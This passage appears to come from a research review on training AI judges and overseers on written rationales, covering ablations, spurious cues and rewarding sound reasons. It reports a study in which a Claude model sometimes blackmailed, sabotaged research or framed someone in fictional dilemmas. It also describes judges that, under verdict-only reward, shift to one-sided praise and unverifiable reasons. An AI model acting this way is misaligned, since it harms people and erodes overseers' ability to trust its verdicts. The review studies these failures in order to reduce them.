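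Before training, the model scored 95.2% on the MATH-500 test. It scored 95.1% after training on blind solutions, which were written without seeing the answer, and 78.9% after training on solutions written with the answer in view. On olympiad problems the gap was 27 points. Blind solutions cut to the same length did no harm, so length did not explain the drop. Solutions written with the answer in view tended to state it early and then give steps leading to it. This habit doesn't help with a new problem, because the model doesn't know the answer in advance.

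Seeing the answer turned out to matter less than the request to justify it. Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible and changed only the instruction:

| Instruction to the writer | MATH-500 after training |
|---|---|
| Answer hidden | 95.1% |
| Reason towards the answer | 78.9% |
| Derive first, then state the answer | 90.7% |
| Two neutral instructions | 93.7% and 94.3% |

This fits an otherwise awkward result from the generative verifier. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini a correct worked solution to use when writing its rationales, and found that this improved the verifier considerably, even though such a solution usually gives the verdict away. They prompted Gemini to check for erroneous steps using the solution, which contains information useful for checking that a bare label lacks. The trained verifier still writes "Expected Answer" beside each step, a phrase from Gemini's prompt,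 although it has no expected answer to consult and has to work one out.

How far the damage carries over to overseers is uncertain. Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice questions. Choosing between two chatbot answers looks more like answering a multiple-choice question than writing a derivation, though checking a proof line by line looks more like the latter. Mahan's third version imitated rationales written with the label in view, and its RewardBench accuracy fell with every round while its accuracy on familiar data held up or rose. But Mahan and colleagues trained it with a learning rate twenty times that of the other versions, which could produce the same pattern by itself. GPT-4's rationales also did harm, even though GPT-4 had not seen the labels, while GRAM-R² improved even though its rationale writer always sees the label.

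Some developers still show the teacher the correct label on purpose. *DART* (2026), a method for tasks where a good answer has to acknowledge differences between demographic groups, asks its teacher to explain the correct classification so that the teacher's own errors don't enter the data. The student's output became more toxic after this training, and the researchers added two stages to find and repair the harmful explanations. There was no comparison with a teacher that hadn't seen the label, so it is unclear whether the label caused the increase.

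### What a right verdict lets through

Hiding the label doesn't stop a writer from getting a two-way verdict right by luck. Suppose a writer understands 60 of 100 cases and guesses on the other 40. About 20 of the guesses will be right, so the filter keeps about 80 rationales, a quarter of which have no sound basis. If the writer understands only 20 cases, the filter keeps 20 good rationales and about 40 lucky ones. The filter therefore works worst on hard material, where people most need the rationales.

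A kept rationale can also be partly wrong. In the problem with the unconverted minutes, the reasoning verifier rejected a correct step on the grounds that the solution should have converted the minutes there, and then computed the same total as the solution. It found the real error one step later. Because the verdict was right, a filter on verdicts would keep the whole rationale, including the mistaken objection.

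In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a correct verdict with misaligned reasons "spurious correctness". Their method, like those of *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) and Sun and colleagues, trains directly on the quality of the reasons instead of assuming that a correct verdict has good ones.

### Blind writing, better filters and human reasons

Writing blind requires nothing extra per rationale, but it loses cases. If the writer never reaches the recorded verdict, the case yields no rationale. The lost cases are disproportionately the hard ones, which is why *STaR* introduced the hint. A developer who needs those cases can use the derive-first instruction as a partial fix. It recovered about two thirds of what the solvers had lost, but nobody appears to have run the same controlled test on overseers.

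Several teams have tried to choose better among the rationales that pass. Zhang and colleagues kept rationales only for solutions where more than half of the samples agreed with the answer checker, mainly as a guard against errors by the checker itself. Chen and colleagues let their writer work blind, discarded wrong verdicts, and ranked the rest by

R* = (average probability of the rationale's tokens) × (average probability of the verdict's tokens).

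The ranking favors rationales that the model wrote with higher token and verdict probabilities, on the idea that hesitant, meandering reasoning makes worse training material. A rationale with an average token probability of 0.66 and a verdict probability of 0.99 scores 0.65, and ranks above one with 0.63 and 0.99. Across three student models, training on randomly chosen rationales with correct verdicts added 4 to 11 points on RewardBench, and choosing them by rank instead added another 0.3 to 0.8 points.

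GRAM-R² uses a different ranking. Its preference-proving model writes four rationales for each label, and the score of a rationale z for a case s with label l is

Score = −log p(z | s, l) / log p(z).

A stock phrase might have a log-probability of −42 by itself and −40 given the case, for a score of −0.95. A rationale about the specific answers might have −100 and −60, for a score of −0.6, so it would be chosen. Wang and colleagues found that choosing the best of four samples this way worked better than taking a single sample, and that choosing from eight added little.

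Both rankings use the model's own probabilities, and neither checks whether a claim is true. A false claim can rank well on the first if it is confident and on the second if it is detailed. Fluency and specificity are useful in training text, but an overseer that learns them without also learning to reason soundly will mostly become more convincing.

A person who writes a rationale has had to reach a verdict, and the rationale usually makes that verdict clear. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, annotators read 75 human rationales without seeing the question or the answers, and could tell which verdict the writer had reached in 99% of cases. The rationales may still not give the writer's actual reasons.

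*GRAM-R²* again gives the clearest measurement of the value of written rationales. It had different models explain the labels on 100,000 pairs, then trained the same Llama student on each set of explanations.

| Writer of the rationales | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 64.7% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on HelpSteer3 | 69.3% | 68.7% |
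| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on HelpSteer3 | 72.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on HelpSteer3 | 74.3% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on HelpSteer3 | 74.8% | 74.4% |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama writer trained on human feedback was more useful for teaching the student than GPT-4o. It also beat a Qwen writer of the same size, which may be the mismatch effect that Mahan and colleagues proposed, since the student was also a Llama model. GPT-4o had merged the annotators' separate comments into single rationales before training, so the feedback wasn't purely human. The comparison also doesn't show that the writer's reasons were truer, because it measured the student's verdicts, which a writer can improve by producing text that is easier to learn from.

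## Which part of a rationale does the teaching

Training on rationales often improves an overseer's verdicts, but better verdicts don't show that it has learned to reason. Adding a rationale changes several things about training at once, and each could produce the gain:

- Learned reasoning. The student learns to work through a case in steps, and the steps lead it to the right answer.
- Extra information. The words of the rationale point to what matters in the case, as "9 May" does in the bridge example, whether or not they form an argument.
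- Extra computation. A language model does about the same amount of work for every token, so any text before the answer gives it more processing, even if the text is meaningless.
- Protection from misleading cues. The rationale ties the answer to relevant features of the case, so the student relies less on a cue that merely happens to match the labels.

To tell these apart, researchers run ablations, in which they corrupt one aspect of the rationales, retrain the student, and measure how much of the gain remains. Most students in these experiments answer questions or classify text, and few judge other models' work.

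### Rationales before and after the answer

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested three small student models on three sets of multiple-choice questions: CommonsenseQA (five options per question), OpenbookQA (elementary science, four options) and QuaRel (comparisons of physical quantities, two options). A larger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote a rationale for each training question, given the correct answer. The students learned to produce the answer alone, the rationale followed by the answer, or the answer followed by the rationale. Two further versions put the tokens of each rationale in random order.

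Each cell gives the accuracy of GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, in that order, in percent.

| Training target | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.11 / 67.77 / 68.53 | 60.20 / 56.81 / 58.15 | 59.05 / 76.82 / 73.39 |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.20 / 70.83 / 70.61 | 69.71 / 63.49 / 65.85 | 66.27 / 79.99 / 74.90 |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.92 / 72.56 / 72.64 | 70.26 / 72.49 / 68.93 | 71.04 / 81.36 / 78.16 |
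| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.56 / 19.37 / 25.80 | 41.64 / 38.81 / 35.17 | 32.88 / 45.28 / 20.52 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.56 / 72.19 / 71.13 | 70.15 / 69.51 / 67.28 | 70.56 / 81.01 / 76.50 |

Rationales helped whether they came before or after the answer, but they helped more after it in all nine comparisons. Shuffling their text lowered accuracy by at most three points when they came after the answer, and by far more when they came before it. On QuaRel, the students that wrote shuffled text first scored below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because they often failed to produce a usable answer.

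When the student gives its answer before the rationale, neither step-by-step reasoning nor extra computation at test time can explain the gain, because the student has written nothing before the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested extra computation directly by putting a fixed number of meaningless placeholder tokens before GPT-2's answer. Accuracy improved, sometimes substantially, up to about eleven placeholders, then levelled off and eventually fell. It never reached the accuracy that real rationales gave, so extra computation may account for part of the gain from a rationale that comes first, but not all of it.

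Masking a rationale's tokens had similar effects to shuffling them. Masking up to about 20% of the tokens hardly changed accuracy, whether the rationale came before or after the answer. When the rationale came first, accuracy fell quickly once 40% were masked, and at 60% the student did worse than one trained on answers alone. When the rationale came last, the student kept some advantage over the answer-only version until more than 60% of the tokens were masked, after which the two performed equally.

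The researchers estimated how much each token in a rationale influenced the answer and kept the top 15, out of an average of 36. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, the words kept include "strength", "throw" and "faster". Placed after the answer, the selected words gave GPT-2 an accuracy of 71.30% on CommonsenseQA, as good as full rationales, and 71.24% when they were in random order. Fifteen words that were merely similar in meaning to the answer gave 63.81%, hardly better than no rationale. Words that human annotators picked as important fell in between, giving GPT-2 67.06% on QuaRel, compared with 59.05% for answers alone and 71.04% for full rationales. The useful words, then, connect the question to its answer, which favours the extra-information explanation.

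### Why position decides whether coherence matters

A language model writes from left to right, and each token depends only on what precedes it. The usual loss for training on rationales therefore scores the answer given the rationale. With x for the question, c for the rationale and v for the answer, putting the answer first changes the loss to

L = −log p(v | x) − log p(c | x, v).

At test time, the rationale-first student has to write its own rationale and answer on the basis of it. Its probability of giving answer v is an average over all the rationales it might write:

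p(v | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(v | x, c).

Suppose a rationale-first student writes a usable rationale in 80% of cases, and answers correctly 90% of the time after a usable one and 30% of the time after a useless one. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If training on shuffled text cuts the share of usable rationales to 20%, accuracy falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. An answer-first student draws its answer directly from p(v | x) before writing the rationale, so a jumbled rationale can't affect that answer.

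A rationale that comes after the answer can still affect what the student learns, because the same weights produce both. To predict that "strength" and "throw" will follow a question about pitching, the model has to represent the question in a way that makes strength relevant, and that representation is also available when it picks the answer. This mechanism is unproven, but it is plausible and one observation fits it. GPT-2 processes text through a stack of layers, and Wadhwa and colleagues estimated its confidence in the right answer at each one. On questions that all versions answered correctly, the answer-first student usually passed 60% confidence by layer 32, the rationale-first student by layer 39 and the answer-only student by layer 44.

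These results leave open whether reasoning before answering is useful. The bodybuilder rationale begins "The answer is B because", so a student that writes it before the formal answer still states its choice in the first few words. The rest of the rationale justifies that choice, whether it comes before or after the formal answer. Shuffling also moves the letter B to a random place in the text, which may partly explain why it did so much damage.

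Some evidence from larger models comes from prompting them, without training them on rationales. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found that GPT-4 mostly classified documents slightly better when it gave the label before the explanation, while the order made no significant difference to Gemini 1.5. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) prompted models of 8 to 24 billion parameters to answer immediately and then add further text. Their answers were best when the prompt asked for a justification, less good when it asked for a statement of confidence, and worst when it asked for a summary. A prompt can affect the answer even when the text it requests comes afterward, so this mechanism differs from the one in training.

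### When the steps are needed

Most of Wadhwa's questions take one inference to answer. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of tasks, 18 in all, from arithmetic to sentiment classification. For each task, they trained LLaMA-2-7B on up to 20,000 examples, once with answers alone and once with a rationale before each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct answer.

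Accuracy was lower with rationales on 11 of the 18 tasks, but all four mathematics tasks gained more than 40 percentage points. The later steps of a multi-step calculation use the results of earlier ones, so writing the steps down lets a small model complete calculations it can't do in a single pass. Learned reasoning is the natural explanation for these gains. It helps less with a task such as sorting news stories by topic.

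To find the cause of the losses, Zhu and colleagues replaced each rationale with an equally long sequence of blank placeholders. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the harm came from the content of the rationales rather than their length or position. They then read 100 cases that the rationale-trained model got wrong and the answer-only model got right. The reasoning was illogical in 57, irrelevant in 18, and only restated the problem in 23. In the other two, it didn't match the conclusion. In one case, the model wrote that a story was about business decisions at Sun Microsystems and classified it as business, when the right category was technology.

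They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sampled ten answers to each question, took the most common one, and treated its share of the ten as the model's confidence. Expected calibration error groups the questions by confidence and averages the gap in each group:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|,

where B_m is a group of questions and N is the total number. If a model is 90% confident on every question but right on only 70%, its error is 0.2. Training on answers alone usually makes a model overconfident, and rationales reduced this damage on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks with the largest improvements, the average error was 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training with rationales. Calibration matters for an overseer because its confidence can help developers decide which cases a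 person should check.

Rationales improved accuracy and calibration on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.97. Zhu and colleagues attribute both effects to difficulty, since harder tasks gained more. Some of this pattern probably comes from how accuracy and calibration are measured. A model that gives the same answer ten times has a confidence of 100%. If it does that on every question, its calibration error equals its error rate, so raising its accuracy also improves its calibration. Tasks with low accuracy also have more room to improve. The link to difficulty also depends on how difficulty is measured. It appeared when the researchers used the answer-only model's accuracy or the length of LLaMA-2's rationales, but not when they used the length of GPT-3.5's.

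Training an overseer on rationales could help it check a derivation but hurt it on a simple classification. Consistent with this, training on bare verdicts gave higher accuracy than training on rationales in the ContractNLI comparison.

### Planted cues

Labels alone can't teach a model to ignore a cue that matches them perfectly, but rationales might. Ludan, Meng and colleagues tested this in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (2023) by planting such cues in training sets of 1,000 examples. In one experiment, every offensive post was longer than the median and every inoffensive one was shorter. Other cues were a present-tense first verb, a plural first noun, and membership of a cluster of texts with similar numerical representations, which people would find hard to notice. The test sets had the natural mix of examples, so a model that relied on the cue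 would do badly.

They fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) either on labels alone or on human-written explanations followed by labels. The last two columns give the correlation between the model's answers and the planted cue, where zero means the model did not rely on the cue.

| Task | Cue planted: labels only | Cue planted: explanations | Correlation: labels only | Correlation: explanations |
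|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two sentences makes sense (ComVE) | 91.9% | 91.7% | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Is a claim true (CREAK) | 69.1% | 79.1% | 0.540 | 0.232 |
| Does one sentence imply another (e-SNLI) | 71.4% | 84.4% | 0.494 | 0.179 |
| Is a post offensive (SBIC) | 67.9% | 70.4% | 0.363 | 0.161 |

Training with explanations reduced the accuracy lost to a planted cue by 1.2, 9.1, 15.4 and 6.5 points on the four tasks, measured against the same model trained without the cue. This is good evidence for the fourth hypothesis, that explanations protect a model from misleading cues. But the protection was incomplete, and it was weak for length, the cue that matters most in overseers. When length was the cue, explanations raised accuracy on offensive posts only from 50.4% to 53.4%, and the answers still correlated with length at 0.67. In three of the four tasks, the explanation-trained model still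 relied on length more than on any other cue.

Without a planted cue, explanations lowered accuracy by one to four points on three of the tasks and raised it by 0.8 points on the fourth. For the smallest GPT-3 model, the average loss was 13.2 points, perhaps because it couldn't write good explanations. In a test with one task and one cue of varying strength, explanations gave higher accuracy only when the correlation between cue and label was above about 0.8. If both are evenly balanced, a correlation of 0.8 means that the cue matches the label in 90% of cases, as in the earlier example where the longer answer won 90 pairs out of 100. This one test suggests that explanations would make little difference to accuracy at that strength.

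Ludan and colleagues then tested whether the explanations had to be relevant by giving each training example the explanation of a different example with the same label. A true claim about the Liberty Bell, for instance, might come with the explanation for another true claim. On the two tasks where explanations had helped most, relevant explanations improved on labels alone by an average of 10.25 points, and mismatched ones by 2.85. The researchers suggest that even an irrelevant explanation may distract the model from the cue.

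The average correlations overstate this smaller benefit. On CREAK, the average correlation with the cue was 0.116 with misplaced explanations and 0.253 with proper ones. But the 0.116 combines positive values for length and tense with −0.427 for the text cluster, where the model had started to favour the opposite answer when the cue was present. The average absolute correlation is about 0.40, so the model still relied heavily on the cues.

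Explanations that GPT-3 wrote when shown the label worked nearly as well as human ones. They added 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. Writing reasons to fit a known label was seriously harmful in the mathematics experiments of Lee and colleagues, but here the label was correct and a brief statement of the relevant fact was enough.

Explanations in a prompt are less dependable. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gave five models eight worked examples each and tested them mainly on questions designed so that relying on surface cues would fail. Explanations that ChatGPT wrote when given human-written samples raised average accuracy for all five models. Explanations it wrote without samples lowered accuracy for four, and human-written explanations raised it for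 only two.

### Borrowed reasons in a safety classifier

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to training an overseer. Its 400-million-parameter model classifies a user's prompt as safe or unsafe. This differs from judging another model's output, but the two jobs are similar, and developers use such classifiers to guard chatbots. One version of the model learned to give only a verdict, and another learned to add a one-sentence reason after the verdict. An 8-billion-parameter model had written the reasons after being shown the correct label.

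The researchers then replaced the reason with something else and retrained the model. The last column shows how often each version wrongly flagged harmless prompts that look harmful. A classifier that reacts to alarming words would do badly on these prompts.

| Text after the verdict in training | Accuracy | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% | 66.0% |
| The same fixed sentence every time | 78.2% | 58.1% |
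| A reason for another prompt, any label | 80.3% | 44.3% |
| A reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 40.7% |
| The reason for this prompt | 82.7% | 29.1% |

Accuracy here is the average of accuracy on safe prompts and accuracy on unsafe prompts. The fixed sentence was as long as the average reason but did not improve accuracy, so a longer target alone isn't enough. Reasons borrowed from other prompts kept 42% to 60% of the gain, and the rest depended on the reason being specific to its prompt. Borrowed reasons kept a larger share of the gain than Ludan's misplaced explanations did, but Ludan's came before the answer, so the student had to generate them at test time.

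Alderete and colleagues point out that the model learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps, and that the sentence then contributed almost nothing to the loss. Borrowed reasons stayed unpredictable to the end and kept changing the weights. These continued updates could be a further source of improvement, unrelated to reasoning or to information about the case.

The four-point gain may be an overestimate. When the researchers halved the verdict-only model's learning rate, it gained 1.67 points, which would put it level with the version trained on randomly borrowed reasons. They didn't retune the version with proper reasons. The experiments with substitutes also used only LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, proper reasons added only 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. The drop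 in false alarms under LoRA is much larger, at 37 points (plus or minus 13), and is the best sign in this study that reasons weaken a shortcut.

### Wrong and meaningless reasoning

Later experiments used reasoning that is fluent but wrong. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) trained models on correct final answers with either correct or incorrect reasoning in the same layout. The models trained on incorrect reasoning answered more accurately on one of three question sets and about as accurately on the other two. But they wrote worse reasoning, especially on one of the sets, which can't be detected by checking only their answers.

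*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written solutions with wrong final answers could still teach a student model more than correct human-written solutions. The study attributes this to style, since model-written text is closer to what the student would write itself. Mahan and colleagues proposed a similar explanation when GPT-4's rationales made their judge worse.

Other results show limits to this tolerance. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found that deleting, inserting or reordering whole steps in long solutions did far more damage than changing the content within steps. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B did best on every category of a fairness test after training only on correct reasoning. Wrong reasoning can therefore be harmful, depending on the task and the kind of error.

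Reinforcement learning can undo some of the damage done by imitating flawed solutions. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, inserted realistic errors into solutions to school mathematics problems and carried the errors through to the end. They varied the type and position of the error and the share of corrupted examples, and sometimes corrupted only the steps or only the final answer. Given two attempts at each test problem, a one-billion-parameter model solved 43.61% after imitating correct solutions and an average of 13.80% when every example was corrupted. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then raised both figures to about 60%.

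Eight examples were enough to prepare the model for this second stage. Each had three lines and a made-up sum, such as 655 + 115 = 26. The model reached 69.30% after reinforcement learning, compared with 35.00% without the examples. Because the sums were wrong, the examples must have taught the layout of an answer rather than arithmetic. Eight examples with correct sums led to 60.93%. Correct sums are unlikely to do harm, so the difference suggests that results vary by several points from run to run.

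This is encouraging for developers who start an overseer on imperfect rationales and then reward its verdicts, but arithmetic is a more favorable case than judging. Bad arithmetic seldom produces the right number, so rewarding the answer also discourages bad steps. But an overseer choosing between two answers can reason badly and still be right half the time. Misra and colleagues also measured recovery by the answers, which doesn't show that the reasoning recovered equally well.

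### Reasons that carried over to new situations

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that teaching a model reasons changed how it acted. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. With transcripts of the same kind in which the assistant also explained its choice in terms of ethics and values, misconduct fell to about 3%.

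Training on a different data set generalized more broadly. In this data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model never has to resist a temptation itself. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the test dilemmas as training on about 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of misconduct.

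The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The advice data cover different situations, and Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, so advice and reasons of ordinary quality did little to reduce it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, found that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. A model can therefore learn different principles from the same examples of good conduct, just as it can from verdicts given without reasons.

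Kutasov and colleagues measured a model's own conduct. Giving advice does involve assessing someone else's options, so in a sense the training carried over from judging to acting. But they did not test whether it would make a model a better judge of other systems.

### What to expect in overseers

The argument about position should hold for any overseer that writes from left to right, whatever its size. A reason written after the verdict can't have produced it, so the reason can help in training but doesn't record how the overseer decided. Putting the verdict first can also save computation, because the overseer can stop there. *You Only Forward Once* (2025) uses this order in one version of a judge that checks several requirements at once.

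The relevance of a rationale's content should matter too. Rationales written for the example at hand worked better than ones borrowed from other examples in both a 175-billion-parameter model and a 400-million-parameter safety classifier, although the tasks and the position of the rationale differed. Both experiments also support the idea that rationales protect against shortcuts, but neither involved comparing long answers from other AI systems. Developers shouldn't treat accurate verdicts as evidence that the training rationales were sound, because student models have learned accurate answers from shuffled and incorrect rationales.

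The advantage of putting the verdict first is less likely to carry over to overseers. Wadhwa's student models had about two billion parameters or fewer and picked from a short list of answers to simple questions. An overseer that checks a proof has to work through it, and the gains in mathematics came from rationales that preceded the answer. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) also found that a model trained to rate text did worse when it learned from final ratings without the thinking that led to them. The losses Zhu and colleagues found on easy tasks may shrink in newer models that write better rationales.

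Word order would also probably matter more in judging. "Strength", "throw" and "faster" point to the bodybuilder in any order. But a rationale about the two bridge summaries has to link A to 9 May and B to 19 May. If its words are shuffled, a reader can no longer tell which summary has the wrong date.

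## Rewarding sound reasons as well as correct verdicts

Models that imitate poor reasons can still learn to give accurate verdicts, so developers who care about an overseer's reasons have to grade those reasons directly. They can do this with reinforcement learning, but they usually reward only the verdict.

Rewarding only correct verdicts can reinforce bad reasoning, as an example from Lai and colleagues shows. A user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and a bulleted list of advice, and the other lectures the user on the amygdala. A judge correctly prefers the first answer, but justifies its choice by saying that bullet points are easier to scan. Lai and colleagues measure this spurious correctness as the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference rationale.

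*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* calls the same failure "deceptive alignment". That term usually means that a model behaves well in training in order to pursue different goals later, which is much more alarming. A judge can favor bullet points without any such plan, so "spurious correctness" is the better name.

### Scoring reasons against a human checklist

The comments that annotators wrote for HelpSteer3 are too loose to compare directly with a judge's reasons. For *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Binghai Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 discard vague remarks and split the comments into atomic reasons, each a specific fault that a reader can check against the answers. The judge lists its own reasons, most important first, and another model matches the two lists one to one, so a broad reason such as "B follows the instructions better" can't count as a match for three human reasons.

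In one of the study's examples, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, built on the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress. The annotators preferred answer B, and their comments came down to four points:

1. A never names the product, and B does.
2. A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
3. A goes over 100 characters once the hashtags count, and B stays under.
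4. B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3-mini reasoned that B describes its ads as "Under 100 Characters", uses emoji and labels each option clearly. It relied on B's stated length without checking A's, and none of its reasons matched the human list. o3 found every point on the list except the hashtags. One of those points, that B omits the idea of playing in advance, counts against the answer o3 chose, so a judge that only praises the winner can't get full marks on a list like this.

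The reward for reasons is average precision. For each of the judge's reasons that matches a human one, take the fraction of reasons up to that rank that match. Add these fractions and divide by the number of human reasons. If a judge's matches are at ranks 1, 3 and 4, and there are four human reasons, the reward is

(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.60.

If the same three matches were at ranks 3, 4 and 5, the score would be (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36, so the judge scores higher when it puts the important reasons first. The joint reward multiplies this score by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong. For the advertisements, o3 and o3-mini would both have received 1 under verdict-only reward, but o3-mini would have received 0 under the joint reward.

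For testing, the study uses a simpler measure called rationale consistency. It is the average share of the human reasons that a judge recovers when it can list only five of its own. The best of 19 recent models recovered about 40%. Although o3 and o3-mini gave similarly accurate verdicts, o3-mini's score was almost 50% lower. The study doesn't report how many of one annotator's reasons a second annotator would recover, so it's hard to tell how far 40% is from the best possible score.

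### How reasons decay when only the verdict counts

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* compares two overseers trained the same way, except that one received the verdict-only reward and the other the joint reward. Rationale consistency was 0.25 before training. It fell to 0.21 with the verdict-only reward and rose to 0.37 with the joint reward.

The kind of reason changed too. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 label the flaws in each reason. Under verdict-only reward, one-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it to the other, rose from 17.8% of reasons to 62.0%. Reasons about style alone and reasons that nobody could check also became more common. Under the joint reward, one-sided praise fell to 0.05%.

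Three other experiments made similar comparisons. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, trained judges to list the differences between two answers and pick out those that matter before deciding. Chen and colleagues, in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, measured how often a judge is right about a single criterion. The table gives the results on HelpSteer3 cases.

| Study and measure | Before | After verdict-only reward | After rewarding both |
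|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*: human reasons recovered | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B model: spurious correctness | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B model: spurious correctness | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, *RightDiff*: spurious correctness | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, *RightDiff*: key evidence recovered | 68.3% | 54.1% | 79.6% |
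| Chen and colleagues, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*: criteria judged correctly | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |

Verdict accuracy rose slightly or held steady under verdict-only reward in the last three studies, so a developer watching only accuracy would have missed the decline. In *RightDiff*, for example, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1% while spurious correctness doubled.

The exception is Lai's 8-billion-parameter model, whose reasons hardly changed. On the two other test sets in that study, its spurious correctness rose by 1.3 and 2.2 points, compared with nearly 9 points on each for the 14-billion-parameter model. Verdict-only reward evidently doesn't always degrade reasons, and it is unclear why it affected only the larger model.

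The four studies are also not fully independent. All of them trained Qwen3 models and used HelpSteer3 for the tests above, and the two by Chen and colleagues share a first author and most of their training data. The absolute levels aren't comparable across studies, because each team built its own references and used a different language model to check matches against them.

The improvements in the last column deserve even less weight because most of these overseers were rewarded for matching references and then tested on the same task, so some improvement was expected. That overlap doesn't explain the decline under verdict-only reward. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also tested its overseers on creative writing, which was outside the training domain, using reasons from a different group of annotators. There the joint reward mainly prevented a decline. It raised rationale consistency by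 only 1.4 points over the untrained model (from 23.9% to 25.3%), while verdict-only reward lowered it to 16.8%.

Rewarding only verdicts can make an overseer's reasons worse, even though it doesn't penalise good ones. Suppose an overseer sometimes checks the evidence, which leads to the right verdict in 75% of cases, and sometimes just praises the answer that looks better, which works in 76%. Verdict-only reward slightly favours praise, and repeated updates can turn that preference into a habit. Suppose also that the reasons behind right verdicts have an average precision of 0.40 with checking and 0.05 with praise. Under the joint reward, checking earns 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 on average and praise earns 0.76 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04. The researchers similarly explain that the model drops careful checking for easier cues because checking takes more work and is only weakly related to the verdict reward. Bare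 labels again leave open how the model reaches its verdicts, and here that affects the text the overseer writes.

Relying on the easier cues can eventually reduce accuracy as well. In *RightDiff*, verdict-only reward raised accuracy from 84.2% to 85.4% on RewardBench but lowered it from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, where style can mislead.

Models that solve problems rather than judge answers show a related pattern. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a model's reasoning affects its answer and whether a verifier can get the answer from the reasoning alone. Rewarding correct answers improved both measures reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Training first on a few good examples of reasoning helped, as did including the two measures in the reward.

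*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards the overseer only for its final verdict. The overseer labels each step of a solution as valid or invalid, then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Developers also use the step labels, even though these earn no reward. The approach may suit solutions in which one invalid step usually makes the result wrong, because the step labels and the verdict are then closely linked. A preference between two chatbot answers isn't linked in this way to any particular reason.

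### Combining the two rewards

Rewarding reasons alone doesn't work. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that an overseer trained this way gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. It had learned to write the expected list of reasons, but nothing in the reward tied the verdict to that list.

The rewards for the verdict and the reasons can be added instead of multiplied. Suppose each is worth up to 1. If they are added, a right verdict with irrelevant reasons earns 1.0, and a wrong verdict with mostly good reasons might earn 0.8. Both earn zero if the rewards are multiplied. Chen and colleagues compared the two designs in *RightDiff*. On HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was 9.8% with addition and 4.6% with multiplication, while accuracy was 75.8% and 77.7%, respectively.

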